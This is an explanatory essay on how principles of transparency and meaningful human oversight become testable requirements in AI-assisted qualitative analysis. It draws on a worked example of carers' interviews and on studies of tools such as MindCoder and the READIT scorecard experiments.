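# Turning trustworthiness principles into working practice in AI-assisted analysis: transparency and meaningful human involvement

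## AI-assisted analysis and the two meanings of trustworthiness

In AI-assisted analysis, a language model does part of the sorting, labelling, summarising or interpreting, and a person is responsible for the result. A language model is an AI system that reads and produces text, such as GPT-5 or Claude. Social scientists now use these systems on interview transcripts, civil servants on the public's replies to consultations, and intelligence analysts on incoming reports. Guidelines for such work commonly call for transparency and meaningful human involvement because the analysis should be trustworthy. However, people who analyse interviews and people who write rules for AI mean different things by "trustworthy".

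### Coding three sentences

Most of this work starts with coding. A code is a short label that an analyst attaches to a passage, a theme is a broader pattern that groups several codes, and a codebook lists both with definitions and examples. Suppose a council has moved its requests for home-care support to an online form, and a researcher interviews people who look after a relative. Here are three invented sentences from her transcripts:

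- "I do the form at night once Mum's asleep, because it times out if I get up to see to her."
- "My daughter fills it in for me, I wouldn't know where to start."
- "They rang to ask how it went and I said fine, you don't like to make a fuss."

Working by hand, the researcher reads the interviews several times and writes a code beside each sentence: *fits the form around care*, *borrows help from family*, *keeps the difficulty from the council*. She decides that all three speakers are doing unseen work that makes the form seem to function, and groups the codes under one theme, *carers absorb the burden of the service and the council does not see it*. In her codebook, she defines the third code (the speaker had trouble and told the council otherwise), gives the sentence as an example, and notes that the code should not be used for people who had no trouble.

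If she uses a language model, she pastes in the transcripts and her research question and asks for codes, each with the words that support it. The model might return *session time-outs*, *reliance on family help* and *reluctance to complain*, under the theme *barriers to using the online form*. None of this is wrong, but a council that read this theme would probably only lengthen the time-out. If it read the researcher's theme, it would also stop trusting the results of its satisfaction calls. She can keep the codes and rewrite the theme, or she can accept everything because it reads well and the report is due.

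Working tools spread this exchange over more steps. *DeTAILS* (Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, 2025) describes one for analysing Reddit posts. The model codes a subset of the posts, the researcher edits the resulting codebook, and the model applies the edited version to the remaining posts. It then clusters the codes into suggested themes, which the researcher can rework. Eighteen qualitative researchers tried the tool and reported that it sped up their work. But the novices sometimes trusted fluent output too readily, and participants spent much of their reflection checking the model's suggestions, at the expense of examining their own assumptions.

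Analysts disagree about whether a model should propose themes at all, partly because they disagree about what a theme is. *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis* sorts thematic analysis, the method of finding themes, into three schools: coding reliability, codebook and reflexive. In the reflexive school, researchers produce themes through their own reading and don't aim for agreement between coders. In the codebook school, a more settled list of codes helps a team stay consistent. A second coder who labels the carers' sentences differently is therefore a problem for a team that wants consistency, but unremarkable for a reflexive team.

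### When a finding deserves belief

A reader of the council's report sees only the theme and has to decide whether to believe it. Qualitative researchers worked on that problem long before language models existed. Guba (1981), in *Criteria for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Naturalistic Inquiries*, proposed four criteria, which he and Yvonna Lincoln developed in their 1985 book *Naturalistic Inquiry*. *Trustworthiness*, a University of Connecticut teaching page on that book, gives the underlying question as how inquirers can persuade their audiences, including themselves, that the findings are "worth paying attention to." Each criterion has a counterpart in experimental research.

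| Criterion | Experimental counterpart | What it asks of the carers study | Traditional practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Internal validity | Would the carers recognise their situation in the theme? | Prolonged engagement, triangulation, member checks |
| Transferability | External validity | Might the theme hold for carers in another town? | Thick description |
| Dependability | Reliability | If the codes shifted during the work, can an outsider follow why? | Audit trail, examined for method |
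| Confirmability | Objectivity | Does the theme come from the transcripts or from the researcher's opinion of the council? | Audit trail, examined for support in the data; reflexivity |

The new names reflect a real difference. Guba assumed that the people in a situation hold several realities, so a researcher has no single true account to compare her findings with. Instead, she tests their credibility with the respondents. Prolonged engagement means staying with them long enough to get past her first impressions. Guba suggested looking at the researcher's journal. If she still describes the local people in it in the same terms after six months, she has probably learned nothing from being there. Triangulation means comparing results from different sources, methods or investigators. In a member check, which Guba thought the most important step, she takes her data and interpretations back to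 the people they came from. Korstjens and Moser (2017), in *Practical guidance to qualitative research. Part 4*, show how much work this can be. In their example, a study of how people learn to manage type 2 diabetes, the researchers sent participants the transcripts, held a meeting halfway through where participants could challenge the interpretations, and presented the final theory at a second meeting.

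Thick description is an account of the setting, sample and procedure that is detailed enough for readers to compare with their own circumstances. Korstjens and Moser point out that the reader makes this comparison because the researcher does not know the reader's setting.

Dependability is the criterion that people most easily misread once software is involved. An experimenter wants an instrument that gives the same reading every time. In fieldwork the instrument is a person, who changes through fatigue but also through learning, so Guba asked for "trackable variance", or change that can be traced to its source. Researchers make it traceable by keeping an audit trail, a record of notes, decisions and intermediate results. Guba took the idea from company accounting, where an auditor checks first that the bookkeeping follows accepted methods and then that documents support the bottom line.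 In research, the first check concerns dependability and the second confirmability. The diabetes researchers had a university-based expert from outside the team do both checks by reading the records and meeting minutes and examining whether the codes followed from the data. Reflexivity, the researcher's examination of how her own position shapes the analysis, adds information to the record that an auditor could not otherwise see.

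Guba claimed only that these practices make a study more likely to be trustworthy, and that they can persuade readers but not compel them to agree. He also warned that stating criteria is different from stating rules for applying them. For example, saying that a study needs triangulation doesn't specify how much or what type. He expected the rules to come from experience.

### The system and the findings

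In AI policy, "trustworthy" usually describes a system. The European Commission's assessment list for trustworthy AI has seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) uses this list to train engineers and reviewers. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define an AI system's trustworthiness as the ability "to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" (quoted in *Update Opacity*, 2026). Reliability, meaning continued correct operation under expected conditions, is one component. Some scholars use the term more broadly. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, traces a shift from trustworthiness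 as a property of a single system towards the institutions in which the system operates.

A system can satisfy every item on such a list even when the findings shouldn't be believed. For example, if the researcher recruited her carers through a notice on the form's confirmation page, the model could code every sentence correctly, protect everyone's data and log each step, but the report would still be wrong about carers in general because those who gave up on the form never saw the notice. Conversely, an analyst can write a sound report with a poor system, such as a model that invents one quotation in twenty, by looking up each quotation in the transcripts and removing the false ones. The findings depend more on the system's reliability when people check less of its output.

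The two questions merge when developers turn criteria for findings into scores for software. *Auto-TA* (2025) presents a system in which several model agents automate thematic analysis, and it uses Lincoln and Guba's four criteria as measures. It scores dependability by how much the wording of themes overlaps between independent runs. A system that printed *barriers to using the online form* on every run would get a perfect score, while one that reached the researcher's theme twice in different words would score lower. This usefully measures stability, but Guba's criterion allowed for change that someone could explain. Credibility and confirmability share a second score, for how closely the themes match the source text. This score comes closer to assessing the findings, but a theme can match the text well and still miss what the carers meant, and the carers have no chance to object.

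*Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), written for software engineering researchers, ties each trustworthiness criterion to what researchers do. For credibility, they must know their data well enough to correct the model. For transferability, they report which model they used and what the humans did. For dependability, they must record the AI components and how they validated or modified the output. For confirmability, colleagues who question the analysis also discuss the AI's part in it.

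### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, and either can exist without the other. Trust can even be justified when the thing trusted is not trustworthy. For example, an analyst who has checked two hundred of a model's labels and found them all correct has good reason to trust the model, but the next batch may still be full of mistakes because the respondents have moved on to a subject the model handles badly.

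Asking analysts whether they trust a tool therefore yields information about the analysts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that perceived trust can be inaccurate because users may misjudge how trustworthy a system is. A satisfaction survey can therefore give a bad tool a high score or a good tool a low one. Even a correct judgment doesn't hold forever. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write code, defines trustworthiness as the properties that justify reliance and argues that nobody can establish it once and for all.

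Many philosophers would add that people rely on a tool rather than trust it, because a tool that fails, such as a broken alarm clock, can disappoint them but not betray them. By this distinction, the council's officers rely on the model and trust the researcher whose name is on the report. This fits AI-assisted analysis rather well, because a person is accountable for the result.

### From a principle to something an analyst does

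Agreement on the principles leaves most of the practical decisions open. Prégent and Grinbaum observe that knowing human oversight matters does not determine its form, who carries it out or at which stage, and that recognising the importance of transparency does not determine what to disclose, to whom or under what conditions. In the carers study, the researcher could simply disclose in a footnote that she used AI, or she could also publish her instructions to the model, the model's version and a list of the codes she changed. Councillors would have little use for most of that, another researcher would want all of it, and the carers might care mainly about whether a company now holds their words. Oversight can vary just as much. One analyst reads every transcript before opening the tool, another skims the finished list of themes and clicks "approve", and both can report that a human reviewed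 the output.

The second analyst's click illustrates a weakness that Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, finds in the oversight of AI agents generally. If oversight checks only whether someone approved an output, a person can satisfy it without understanding the output. Lumbroso objects to approving work when nobody could retrieve the reasoning behind it. He does not object to approval itself, since even a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

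In *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis*, a design study of a text-coding tool, Gao, Prakash and colleagues (2025) identify a lack of practices that are "both acceptable to analysts and meaningful in application". These are separate requirements. A practice is acceptable if analysts will actually do it in the course of their work. It is meaningful if it achieves what the principle was for: transparency should let someone detect a weak finding, and human involvement should get a wrong result changed. Acceptability matters because analysts can rush a step they find pointless, or abandon the tool. Sharma and colleagues note that researchers often prefer laborious manual coding to an opaque system they cannot fully trust. Practices also need to be meaningful because a step that everyone performs but that catches no problems still makes the record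 look reassuring.

A practice can please people without serving its purpose, and explanations of AI answers are an example. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictitious model. They varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had clickable sources. With explanations, participants felt more confident, rated the answer's justification more highly, and relied more on the answers, including wrong ones. If explanations are meant to help people tell good output from bad, these did not. Sources did better, reducing reliance on wrong answers and increasing it on correct ones.

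The opposite failure appears in work on cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that make users think before they can go on. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) recount an earlier finding by Buçinca and colleagues that requiring people to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong cut over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but that users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental load, yet users found it more helpful to be asked to imagine changing a step of the plan.

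None of these participants was coding interviews. They also had to complete the irritating step, whereas an analyst with four thousand consultation replies and a deadline can click through it, so a practice that works in the laboratory may do little in an office. The experimenters in the Theta study also knew which answers were wrong, so they could count how often people accepted them. Someone can usually establish the right answer for a quotation or a simple label too, but nobody can do so for the theme about the carers, which makes the test of purpose hardest to apply to the interpretive part of the work.

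## How a principle becomes a requirement that can be checked

To find out whether a practice serves its purpose, a team first has to write the purpose down in a form that the practice could fail to meet. One tool for this from the ethics of technology is the values hierarchy, which Van de Poel first proposed in 2013 and describes in *Design for values* (2024). The top level contains values such as privacy or transparency. The second contains norms, which state what respecting the value means in a particular setting, and the third contains design requirements, which are specific enough to build.

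A designer can work down from a value to the features that support it, or work up from an existing feature by asking what it is for. Working up suits an organisation that has already bought its software. If a coding tool shows a confidence score beside each label and nobody on the team can name the norm it serves, the score may serve no real purpose.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, follow van de Poel in listing four meanings of "for the sake of". In the carers study, linking a theme to its passages is a means to transparency. A complete codebook is a goal that contributes to it. Numbering every sentence in the transcripts enables the links, though it discloses nothing by itself. Asking the carers for permission to publish anonymised extracts removes an obstacle. The distinction matters when auditing the tool, because a developer could number every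 sentence, never build the links, and still report work done for the sake of transparency.

### Why one principle needs several requirements

Each step down the hierarchy is a choice that people can disagree with. Aizenberg and van den Hoven give the example of stakeholders who take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. Those norms might be insufficient or irrelevant in another setting.

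Some of the disagreement is about what the value itself means. Van de Poel imagines a health app that has to respect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect little data and delete it after a time. If privacy means control, the app needs a screen where users can grant and withdraw permission, and a database that records their decisions. If privacy means that information goes only where people would consider it appropriate, the designers must establish beforehand who may see a record, for example a doctor but not an employer. An app designed for one of these meanings could fail an audit based on another.

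Even when people agree on what a principle means, they usually need more than one requirement for it. Developers who pick only one will tend to pick the one they can already meet. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) identifies 43 requirements for documenting AI models, drawn mainly from 26 guidelines. Three concern accuracy: developers should explain the quality of their data and results, how they keep the model accurate over time, and what affects its accuracy. The paper also examines ten model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model to its users. All ten covered data and results, but none explained how the developers would keep the model accurate.

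Organisations can also have the top and bottom levels of the hierarchy but lack those in between. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational with more than 50 business units. It had a charter of principles, as well as software for assessing fairness and explaining models, but its teams still asked which metrics mattered for their own use case, and often nobody could tell them.

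### Two chains that end in a number

A requirement specifies what a team should build. To check it, the team also needs a feature that implements the requirement, an indicator that someone can observe in use, and a threshold that separates a pass from a fail. *Let it RAIN for Social Good*, a 2022 paper on a reusable hierarchy of norms, allows for indicators in the form of assessment questions, automatic tests and continual monitoring, so a team could check the same norm with a form that someone fills in once or a count that software repeats every day.

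The table takes two principles through all six steps for the carers study. The features and numbers are invented.

| Step | Transparency | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The analysis should be transparent | People should stay meaningfully involved |
| Norm | A council officer who doubts a theme can find out what it rests on | A person who knows the interviews corrects wrong labels before the report goes out |
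| Design requirement | Every theme leads to the passages behind it, and every quotation matches the transcript | The reviewer reads each passage before seeing the model's label, and can change or reject the label |
| Feature | Links from themes to passages; an automatic search for each quotation | A review screen that shows the passage first and has no button for approving a whole batch |
| Indicator | Share of quotations that match; share of sampled links that a second reader finds supportive | Share of planted errors that the reviewer corrects |
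| Threshold | All quotations; 90 of 100 links | 16 of 20 planted errors |

The transparency chain is written for the council officer, and another researcher would need a different one. The officer's chain has two indicators because a quotation can match the source word for word and still have nothing to do with the theme. Software can count the exact matches, but a person has to judge whether each quotation supports the theme.

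How strict a 90% threshold is depends on how many links that person reads. Suppose one link in five is bad. If she samples 20 links and passes the tool when at least 18 are good, it will pass by luck about one time in five. If she samples 100 and requires at least 90 good links, it will pass less than one time in a hundred.

A tool could meet both thresholds and still mislead the officer, because the links lead only to passages that support a theme. If four carers found the online form easier than the old phone line, nothing in this chain would show her that. The team could also require the tool to list the passages that count against each theme.

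Choosing the indicator is the difficult step in the human-involvement chain. A low override rate (the share of the model's labels that the reviewer changes) is hard to interpret, because a reviewer who changes 4 labels in 400 may have an excellent model or may have stopped reading. Planted errors help to tell these cases apart. A colleague replaces 20 correct labels with wrong ones, and the team counts how many the reviewer corrects. The team should also count the correct labels she changes to wrong ones, because a reviewer who rejected every label would catch all 20 errors.

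The norm assumes that the reviewer can do the job. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) cites an argument by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that people at the end of a process cannot oversee it effectively if they lack knowledge, cognitive capacity or practical control. Each of these three needs suggests a further requirement, whatever legal definition of human involvement applies. The reviewer could read ten transcripts in full before she starts, check no more than a set number of labels per hour, and have the right to hold back the report.

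Catching wrong labels is also only part of the purpose of coding. Aizenberg and van den Hoven distinguish the goal of an activity from the value of the practice itself. When a university counsellor helps a student choose courses, the goal is a suitable curriculum, but the meetings also give the student support and may uncover interests she didn't know she had. Similarly, the goal of coding is a set of sound labels, but the researcher also gets to know her interviews while coding. That is how she noticed that carers were hiding their trouble from the council, which a reviewer could miss even after correcting 19 of the 20 planted errors.

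### Where analysts' testimony enters

So far the designer has made every choice, but the people who do the work can correct those choices at almost any step. They can say what a principle would mean in their job and which requirements they could accept, such as the six that Gao and colleagues propose for text-coding tools. They can also say how many errors would make an output useless to them, which provides a basis for the threshold.

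Practitioners can even supply the answers against which an indicator is scored. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, a 2026 experiment, participants prepared for a negotiation over a camp and its humanitarian operations, some with AI support. Two frontline negotiators used the case record to draw up a table of 29 possible proposals across seven issues. The experimenters froze the table, and a separate language model then matched each participant's proposed package to it without seeing the risk labels. The score therefore reflected the risks a proposal would introduce, rather than how many issues the participant mentioned.

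Testimony is evidence about what a norm should be, but it doesn't settle the matter. Van de Poel argues that designers should ask what reasons there are to pursue stakeholders' values, rather than take those values at face value. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees had helped develop a screening tool for workers who might be victims of forced labour. Frontline practitioners supported collecting photographs to distinguish workers with similar names, but the development team left photographs out because it decided they carried too much risk of harm to the workers. Analysts' complaints about an irritating review step need similar scrutiny.

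### A scorecard built from intelligence standards

One way to turn principles into checkable requirements comes from intelligence work, and researchers have tested it with practitioners. Since 2015, the US directive ICD 203 has set nine standards for analysis written by people. Analysts should describe their sources, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, address the customer's needs, argue logically, explain changes from earlier judgments, judge accurately, and use visuals where they help. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) applies the same standards to AI systems. Its scorecard, MAST, rates a system on each standard from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent").

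The third standard, for example, requires a human analyst to keep intelligence separate from assumptions and judgments. Blasch and colleagues take this to mean that a tool that summarises reports should keep the summary separate from the reports behind it. A tool could earn a rating of "good" by stating how many reports a summary came from, linking to them, and documenting the assumptions behind its data and model. One advantage of the standards was that intelligence analysts already accepted them as a description of good work.

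*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turned the scorecard into a design process. Designers set a target rating for each standard, propose features to reach it, have outsiders rate a mock-up, and compare those ratings with the target. The researchers tried this on READIT, a tool to help intelligence analysts write reports, which they first designed for monitoring social media. Forty-three people recruited online watched a walk-through of either a version with many transparency features or a minimal one. The fuller version scored higher on eight of the nine standards and on trust, and the researchers concluded that their designs had met their scorecard goals. But pilot participants and project stakeholders indicated that the tool would not make a credible prototype for real analysts, and the researchers had no suitable data for it. Neither problem had shown up in the scorecard ratings,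 and the researchers redesigned both the tool and its use case.

### Higher ratings without better work

*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) tested the redesigned READIT on 23 analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security. Each had about an hour to search news documents from a fictional city, uncover a terrorist plot and write a 250-word report. Eleven used a high-scoring version, which let them open the original documents, see numerical similarity scores and read a datasheet about the model. Twelve used a low-scoring version, which gave them summaries without the originals. Four researchers graded the reports against the known solution.

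In a parallel experiment, 146 airport security officers decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with advice from a face-matching tool called Facewise. The high-scoring version of the tool displayed the system's confidence and offered details about how it reached its answer. In the table of average results, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two versions.

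| Measure | Analysts, high version | Analysts, low version | Officers, high version | Officers, low version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total (9 to 36) | 27.8* | 19.9 | 26.5* | 21.0 |
| General trust (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 4.42 | 4.62* | 4.18 |
| Trust in the tool's purpose (1 to 7) | 4.09* | 2.77 | 3.87 | 3.53 |
| Quality of the work | 2.82 (report grade) | 3.33 (report grade) | 0.77 (accuracy) | 0.75 (accuracy) |

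Users rated the designers' versions differently, but Salehi and colleagues made this easier by including a description of the relevant feature with each question. For example, analysts who rated the low version on alternatives read that READIT could not show alternative results, and gave it 1.25 out of 4. On customer relevance, where the two descriptions largely overlapped, the versions scored 3.18 and 3.17. Salehi and colleagues answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that independent users gave the ratings. That is a fair point, but it shows that people recognised the features as belonging to the standards, not whether the features helped.

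The gain in trust was significant among the officers on only one of two questionnaires, and among the analysts only on the part about the tool's purpose. Across both groups, people who gave higher scorecard ratings also reported more trust.

None of this led to measurably better work. The analysts with the fuller version wrote slightly worse reports on average, though with 23 people that could easily be chance. Grades varied so widely that the data are compatible with the fuller version lowering them by as much as two points or raising them by as much as one. An experiment this small would have a good chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference were about four times as large as the one it found. So the results cannot show either that the extra features harmed the reports or that they made no difference.

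The officers' experiment is more informative because its 73 people per group are enough to show that an accuracy gain of more than about five percentage points is unlikely. Officers with the high version also took longer over each decision, 13.3 seconds against 11.3. A checklist can therefore raise people's ratings of a tool, and to some extent their trust in it, without improving their work enough for these experiments to detect. One added feature may even have misled the analysts. Salehi and colleagues suspect that some people took bubble size in READIT's topic graph as a sign of importance, when it indicated how normal a topic was and the task was to find something abnormal.

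*Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, adds that the scorecard's connection to appropriate trust or trustworthiness "remains an open question". The experiments did not test whether people trusted the tools more when the tools were right.

Both tools also predate current models. READIT ran on BERT, a language model several generations older than today's, and the researchers improved its output by hand. A current model would write better summaries in both versions, so there's no obvious reason it would make the extra features more useful. It could also write more persuasive explanations, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations increased people's reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones.

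Some later evaluations measure the work directly, as the negotiation experiment did, but the choice of task can still determine whether a team concludes that a model is good enough. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a 2026 review, contrasts two tests of language models on cyber-threat intelligence. On structured knowledge questions, GPT-4o outperformed human experts. The other test, CyberThreat-Eval, followed an actual analyst workflow in which models judged the relevance of 488 articles, searched further from 55 web pages, and drafted a report. No model met the standard for operational use. GPT-4o is now well out of date, so both results are weak evidence about current models.

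### The institutional objection

Do-Ngoc and Carmel dispute the assumption behind writing out a chain, which is that principles fail in practice because nobody has translated them well enough. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems against human trafficking, in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. Most were committed to the cause, yet they understood the same principles very differently.

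A requirement to make everything traceable, for example, would serve a dark-web investigator's norm but violate a chatbot designer's. One interviewee's organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be experiencing exploitation. Because an abuser might be watching, the chatbot has a quick-exit button and no user accounts, and its sessions reset after two hours of inactivity. An investigator who works with dark-web data, by contrast, needs traces to find victims, and putting data protection above everything else hinders that work.

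Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that people's institutions and professions shape which concerns they notice and can act on. Some concerns go unnoticed. Another investigator had nothing to add when asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling. People set other concerns aside for competing priorities, as did a developer of supply-chain software who said "we still need to drive revenue first." People may also lack the means to act. One interviewee wanted to work closely with the future users of a forced-labour risk tool, but the interviewee's fellowship provided neither the resources nor the mandate. Even when a concern does shape a tool, nobody may adopt it, or people may stop maintaining it when staff leave.

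Do-Ngoc and Carmel call for lasting arrangements, with dedicated resources, that let affected communities use their knowledge to change a design. They think that a checklist alone, even a better one, may be too rigid for choices people make under uncertainty, and that separate technical and ethical reviews overlook what designers deliberately left out.

Their interviews show several ways in which concerns get lost, but not how common each one is. They relied on people's own accounts, did not observe anyone building or using the systems, and did not interview survivors. The interviews also do not rule out poor translation as a cause in other organisations. The teams in the multinational studied by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues wanted to know which metrics applied to their work, and they could have learned this from a written chain.

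Translating a principle into a requirement step by step helps most when a concern loses to another priority or fades after the design stage. If the threshold is catching 16 of 20 planted errors, someone has accepted four misses, and others can ask who decided that and why. If the team repeats the count every month, it can notice that a feature has stopped working. The same steps can also cover features deliberately left out. In the workers' screening tool, the decision about photographs could become a requirement to store none, checked by a count of stored photographs that should stay at zero.

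A chain can include only norms that its authors thought of. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, go further and argue that trust is a relationship people build over time, so a system cannot possess it by complying with standards. Still, they want designers to document whom they consulted and how they encoded those people's values. A hierarchy that recorded who proposed each norm would provide part of that documentation and make it easier to see who was left out.

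A chain also cannot give a reviewer time or authority, although it can show that she lacks them. If she needs 20 seconds for each of 400 labels, the review takes more than two hours, so a manager who allows one hour makes the requirement impossible to meet. If she corrects only 11 of the 20 planted errors, the threshold matters only if someone has the authority to delay the report.

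## Six requirements for a text-coding tool and how they were tested

The six requirements that Gao and colleagues propose for text-coding tools come from the design of a single tool, MindCoder. In this web application, a language model groups passages, suggests codes and drafts a report, and an analyst can step in at each stage. Gao, Shu and Yeo (2025) described and tested early versions in *MindCoder*. Later that year, a larger team set out the six requirements in *Efficiency with Rigor!* and tested a revised version with analysts and outside readers. Few studies go from general principles to a working tool and its evaluation. In this one, the analysts and the readers gave different verdicts.

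### From ten papers to a mock-up

Gao and colleagues started from ten earlier works, including Lincoln and Guba's 1985 book and recent papers on trustworthy AI, and sorted the ideas in them under efficiency, transparency and human involvement. Work on audit trails suggested that a tool should record research decisions and changes. Other papers recommended that the model justify its key decisions and that users see its intermediate output. A paper on prompt chaining, which splits a large task into small ones and feeds each output into the next, suggested a way to produce that intermediate output.

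The researchers then showed eight practitioners a mock-up with five steps: defining one's needs, grouping passages, labelling the groups, forming concepts, and viewing the results. After the interviews, the list asked for six things:

- a transparent chain of steps
- control by the analyst
- people who interpret rather than validate
- a choice of how deeply to engage
- active prompts to reflect
- records that people can reuse

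Most of the eight were broadly positivist, which roughly means they expected careful coders to find much the same patterns in a text. They mostly wanted the model's grouping to work better. A researcher from the reflexive school might have objected to the model grouping anything before she had read it.

### What the practitioners wanted changed

An analyst who pastes interviews into a chatbot and asks for themes can't easily tell how much of the material the model used. To fix this, MindCoder splits the analysis into stages, shows the result of each one, and gives every passage an ID and a file name that stay with it until the final report. Several practitioners found the early design too linear because its stages ran in one direction. One explained that while labelling, they might have an idea that sent them back to an earlier stage to look for more examples. The revised tool lets users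 return to any stage and carries their changes forward.

Practitioners wanted control both before and after the model ran. One pointed out that an analyst concerned with an app's downloads would sort the same data differently from one concerned with its speed. MindCoder therefore first lets the analyst enter research questions, choose the number of groups and supply examples of earlier coding. This control is limited. In an early version, users could change these settings but not most of the underlying prompts. One user who looked at a finished report could not tell whether to trust it, because the prompts might not have matched what the user wanted. The final prompt was about 6,000 words long, which is a lot for users to check against their own intentions.

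A feature that makes people interpret rather than validate is harder to build. Validating means comparing the model's label with the passage and accepting or rejecting it, as the reviewer does when she looks for planted errors, while interpreting means deciding what the passages mean. One practitioner was impressed by language models but doubted that a model could categorise data on their behalf without knowing who they were. MindCoder takes over mechanical work such as grouping and validation, and the analyst can regroup passages, rename codes and write her own definitions. However, the model still suggests a name and a definition first, which can lead to anchoring, where a suggestion someone has already seen influences their later judgment. Somebody also has to check whether the software validates well.

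Users can choose how deeply to engage because some projects need less interpretation than others. One user of an early version worked with a design team that repeated much the same analysis every week and would have welcomed automation. That version let users produce a report in three to five minutes with a single click, or open and edit each stage. Another user said that depth "comes from me choosing to engage with it that way." This choice is convenient, but an analyst with a deadline can choose not to engage, and nobody could tell from her codebook unless the tool recorded which stages she opened.

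One practitioner wanted to ask many questions of the same data and see how the framing changed the model's later steps. MindCoder lets users change the research question at any time and rerun the later steps. In the carers study, the researcher could first ask what makes the form difficult and then ask what carers do to make it work. Help from a daughter might appear as a barrier under the first question and as unpaid labour under the second. By comparing the results, the researcher could notice an assumption she had missed.

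But an analyst who is happy with her first question has no reason to try another, which is why the requirement includes active prompts. A useful prompt would interrupt her, perhaps by asking which carers her question leaves out. It would also have to get her to do more than check the model, which is as far as most of the reflection went in the study by Sharma and colleagues.

The case for reusable records came partly from users' frustration with an early version. One user worried about losing good codes by accidentally refreshing the page, and another wanted to refine the codes on one transcript and apply them to the next. The later version logs users' interactions step by step. Such a log can serve both the analyst, who needs the latest codebook to reuse, and an outside auditor, who also needs the codes the analyst dropped and the reasons for dropping them.

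### From upload to codebook

Gao and colleagues illustrate the workflow with an invented researcher, Alice, who has just finished a set of interviews. Suppose they are the interviews with carers. Alice uploads the transcripts, and the model splits them into short chunks, each labelled with its file name and a number. She checks the splits and enters her research question, the number of groups she wants and any codes from earlier work. If she has no clear question yet, she can leave that box empty for now.

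The model then gathers chunks on similar topics into "cards". One card might hold "They rang to ask how it went and I said fine" and a few similar remarks, and another, complaints about waiting on the phone. Alice can search the cards by keyword, delete passages, add cards or have the model group everything again.

In the next stage, the model groups cards under codes. It might put both of these cards under *contacting the council*. If Alice reads the passages under that code, she will see that the people who said "fine" were doing something different from the people who complained. She can deselect the card for the "fine" group, which moves it to a list of leftovers, and make a new code from it. The tool will suggest a name of two to six words, or she can type her own, such as *keeps the difficulty from the council*.

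The model then combines the codes into concepts, which correspond roughly to themes, and writes a definition for each. Alice can rewrite a concept's name and definition and change which codes belong to it. Finally, she gets a report and a diagram, such as a mind map, in which she can click on any concept or code to see its passages. She exports all this as a PDF with the concepts, codes and grouped passages, including their file names.

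Alice could also have reached the PDF without opening *contacting the council*. The passages would still be there, correctly linked to a code that didn't capture their main point.

### How much of the text survives

The links are useful only if the passages still contain what the carers said. MindCoder's model reprints the text as it sorts it, so it can drop or change words along the way. The final prompt forbids this and demands that every chunk contain exactly the original text. To find out how well the model obeyed, Gao and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either of them:

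J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentence "I do the form at night once Mum's asleep" has nine distinct words. If the model keeps only "I do the form at night", the two versions share six of those nine words, so the similarity is 67%. If it writes "I complete the form at night", they share five of the ten distinct words that appear across both versions, so the similarity is 50%. Both omissions and additions therefore lower the similarity.

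The similarity averaged 89.6%, but it was only 66.3% for meeting transcripts. If the model added no new words, about a third of the distinct words in those transcripts were lost.

An earlier test helps explain the gap. The researchers ran MindCoder five times on each of 36 documents, which were blogs, emails, meeting transcripts, Wikipedia articles, and posts from the question-and-answer sites Quora and Stack Overflow. They measured the proportion of words that remained, so the figures are not directly comparable with the Jaccard scores. Around half of the text remained for documents of 2,000 to 4,000 words, compared with about 26% for meetings. The researchers attributed the lower figure to small talk and a lack of clear paragraphs, which made meetings harder to divide. Most of the loss happened in the first step, when the model sorted the original text into topics, and later steps were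 fairly stable.

That explanation is not very reassuring for interview research. The carers' transcripts are also records of speech, and "I said fine, you don't like to make a fuss" can look like small talk. If the model drops it in the first step, Alice will not find it under any code, and she may miss the theme about carers who hide their trouble. She can't detect the loss by following her links, because they lead only to passages the model kept.

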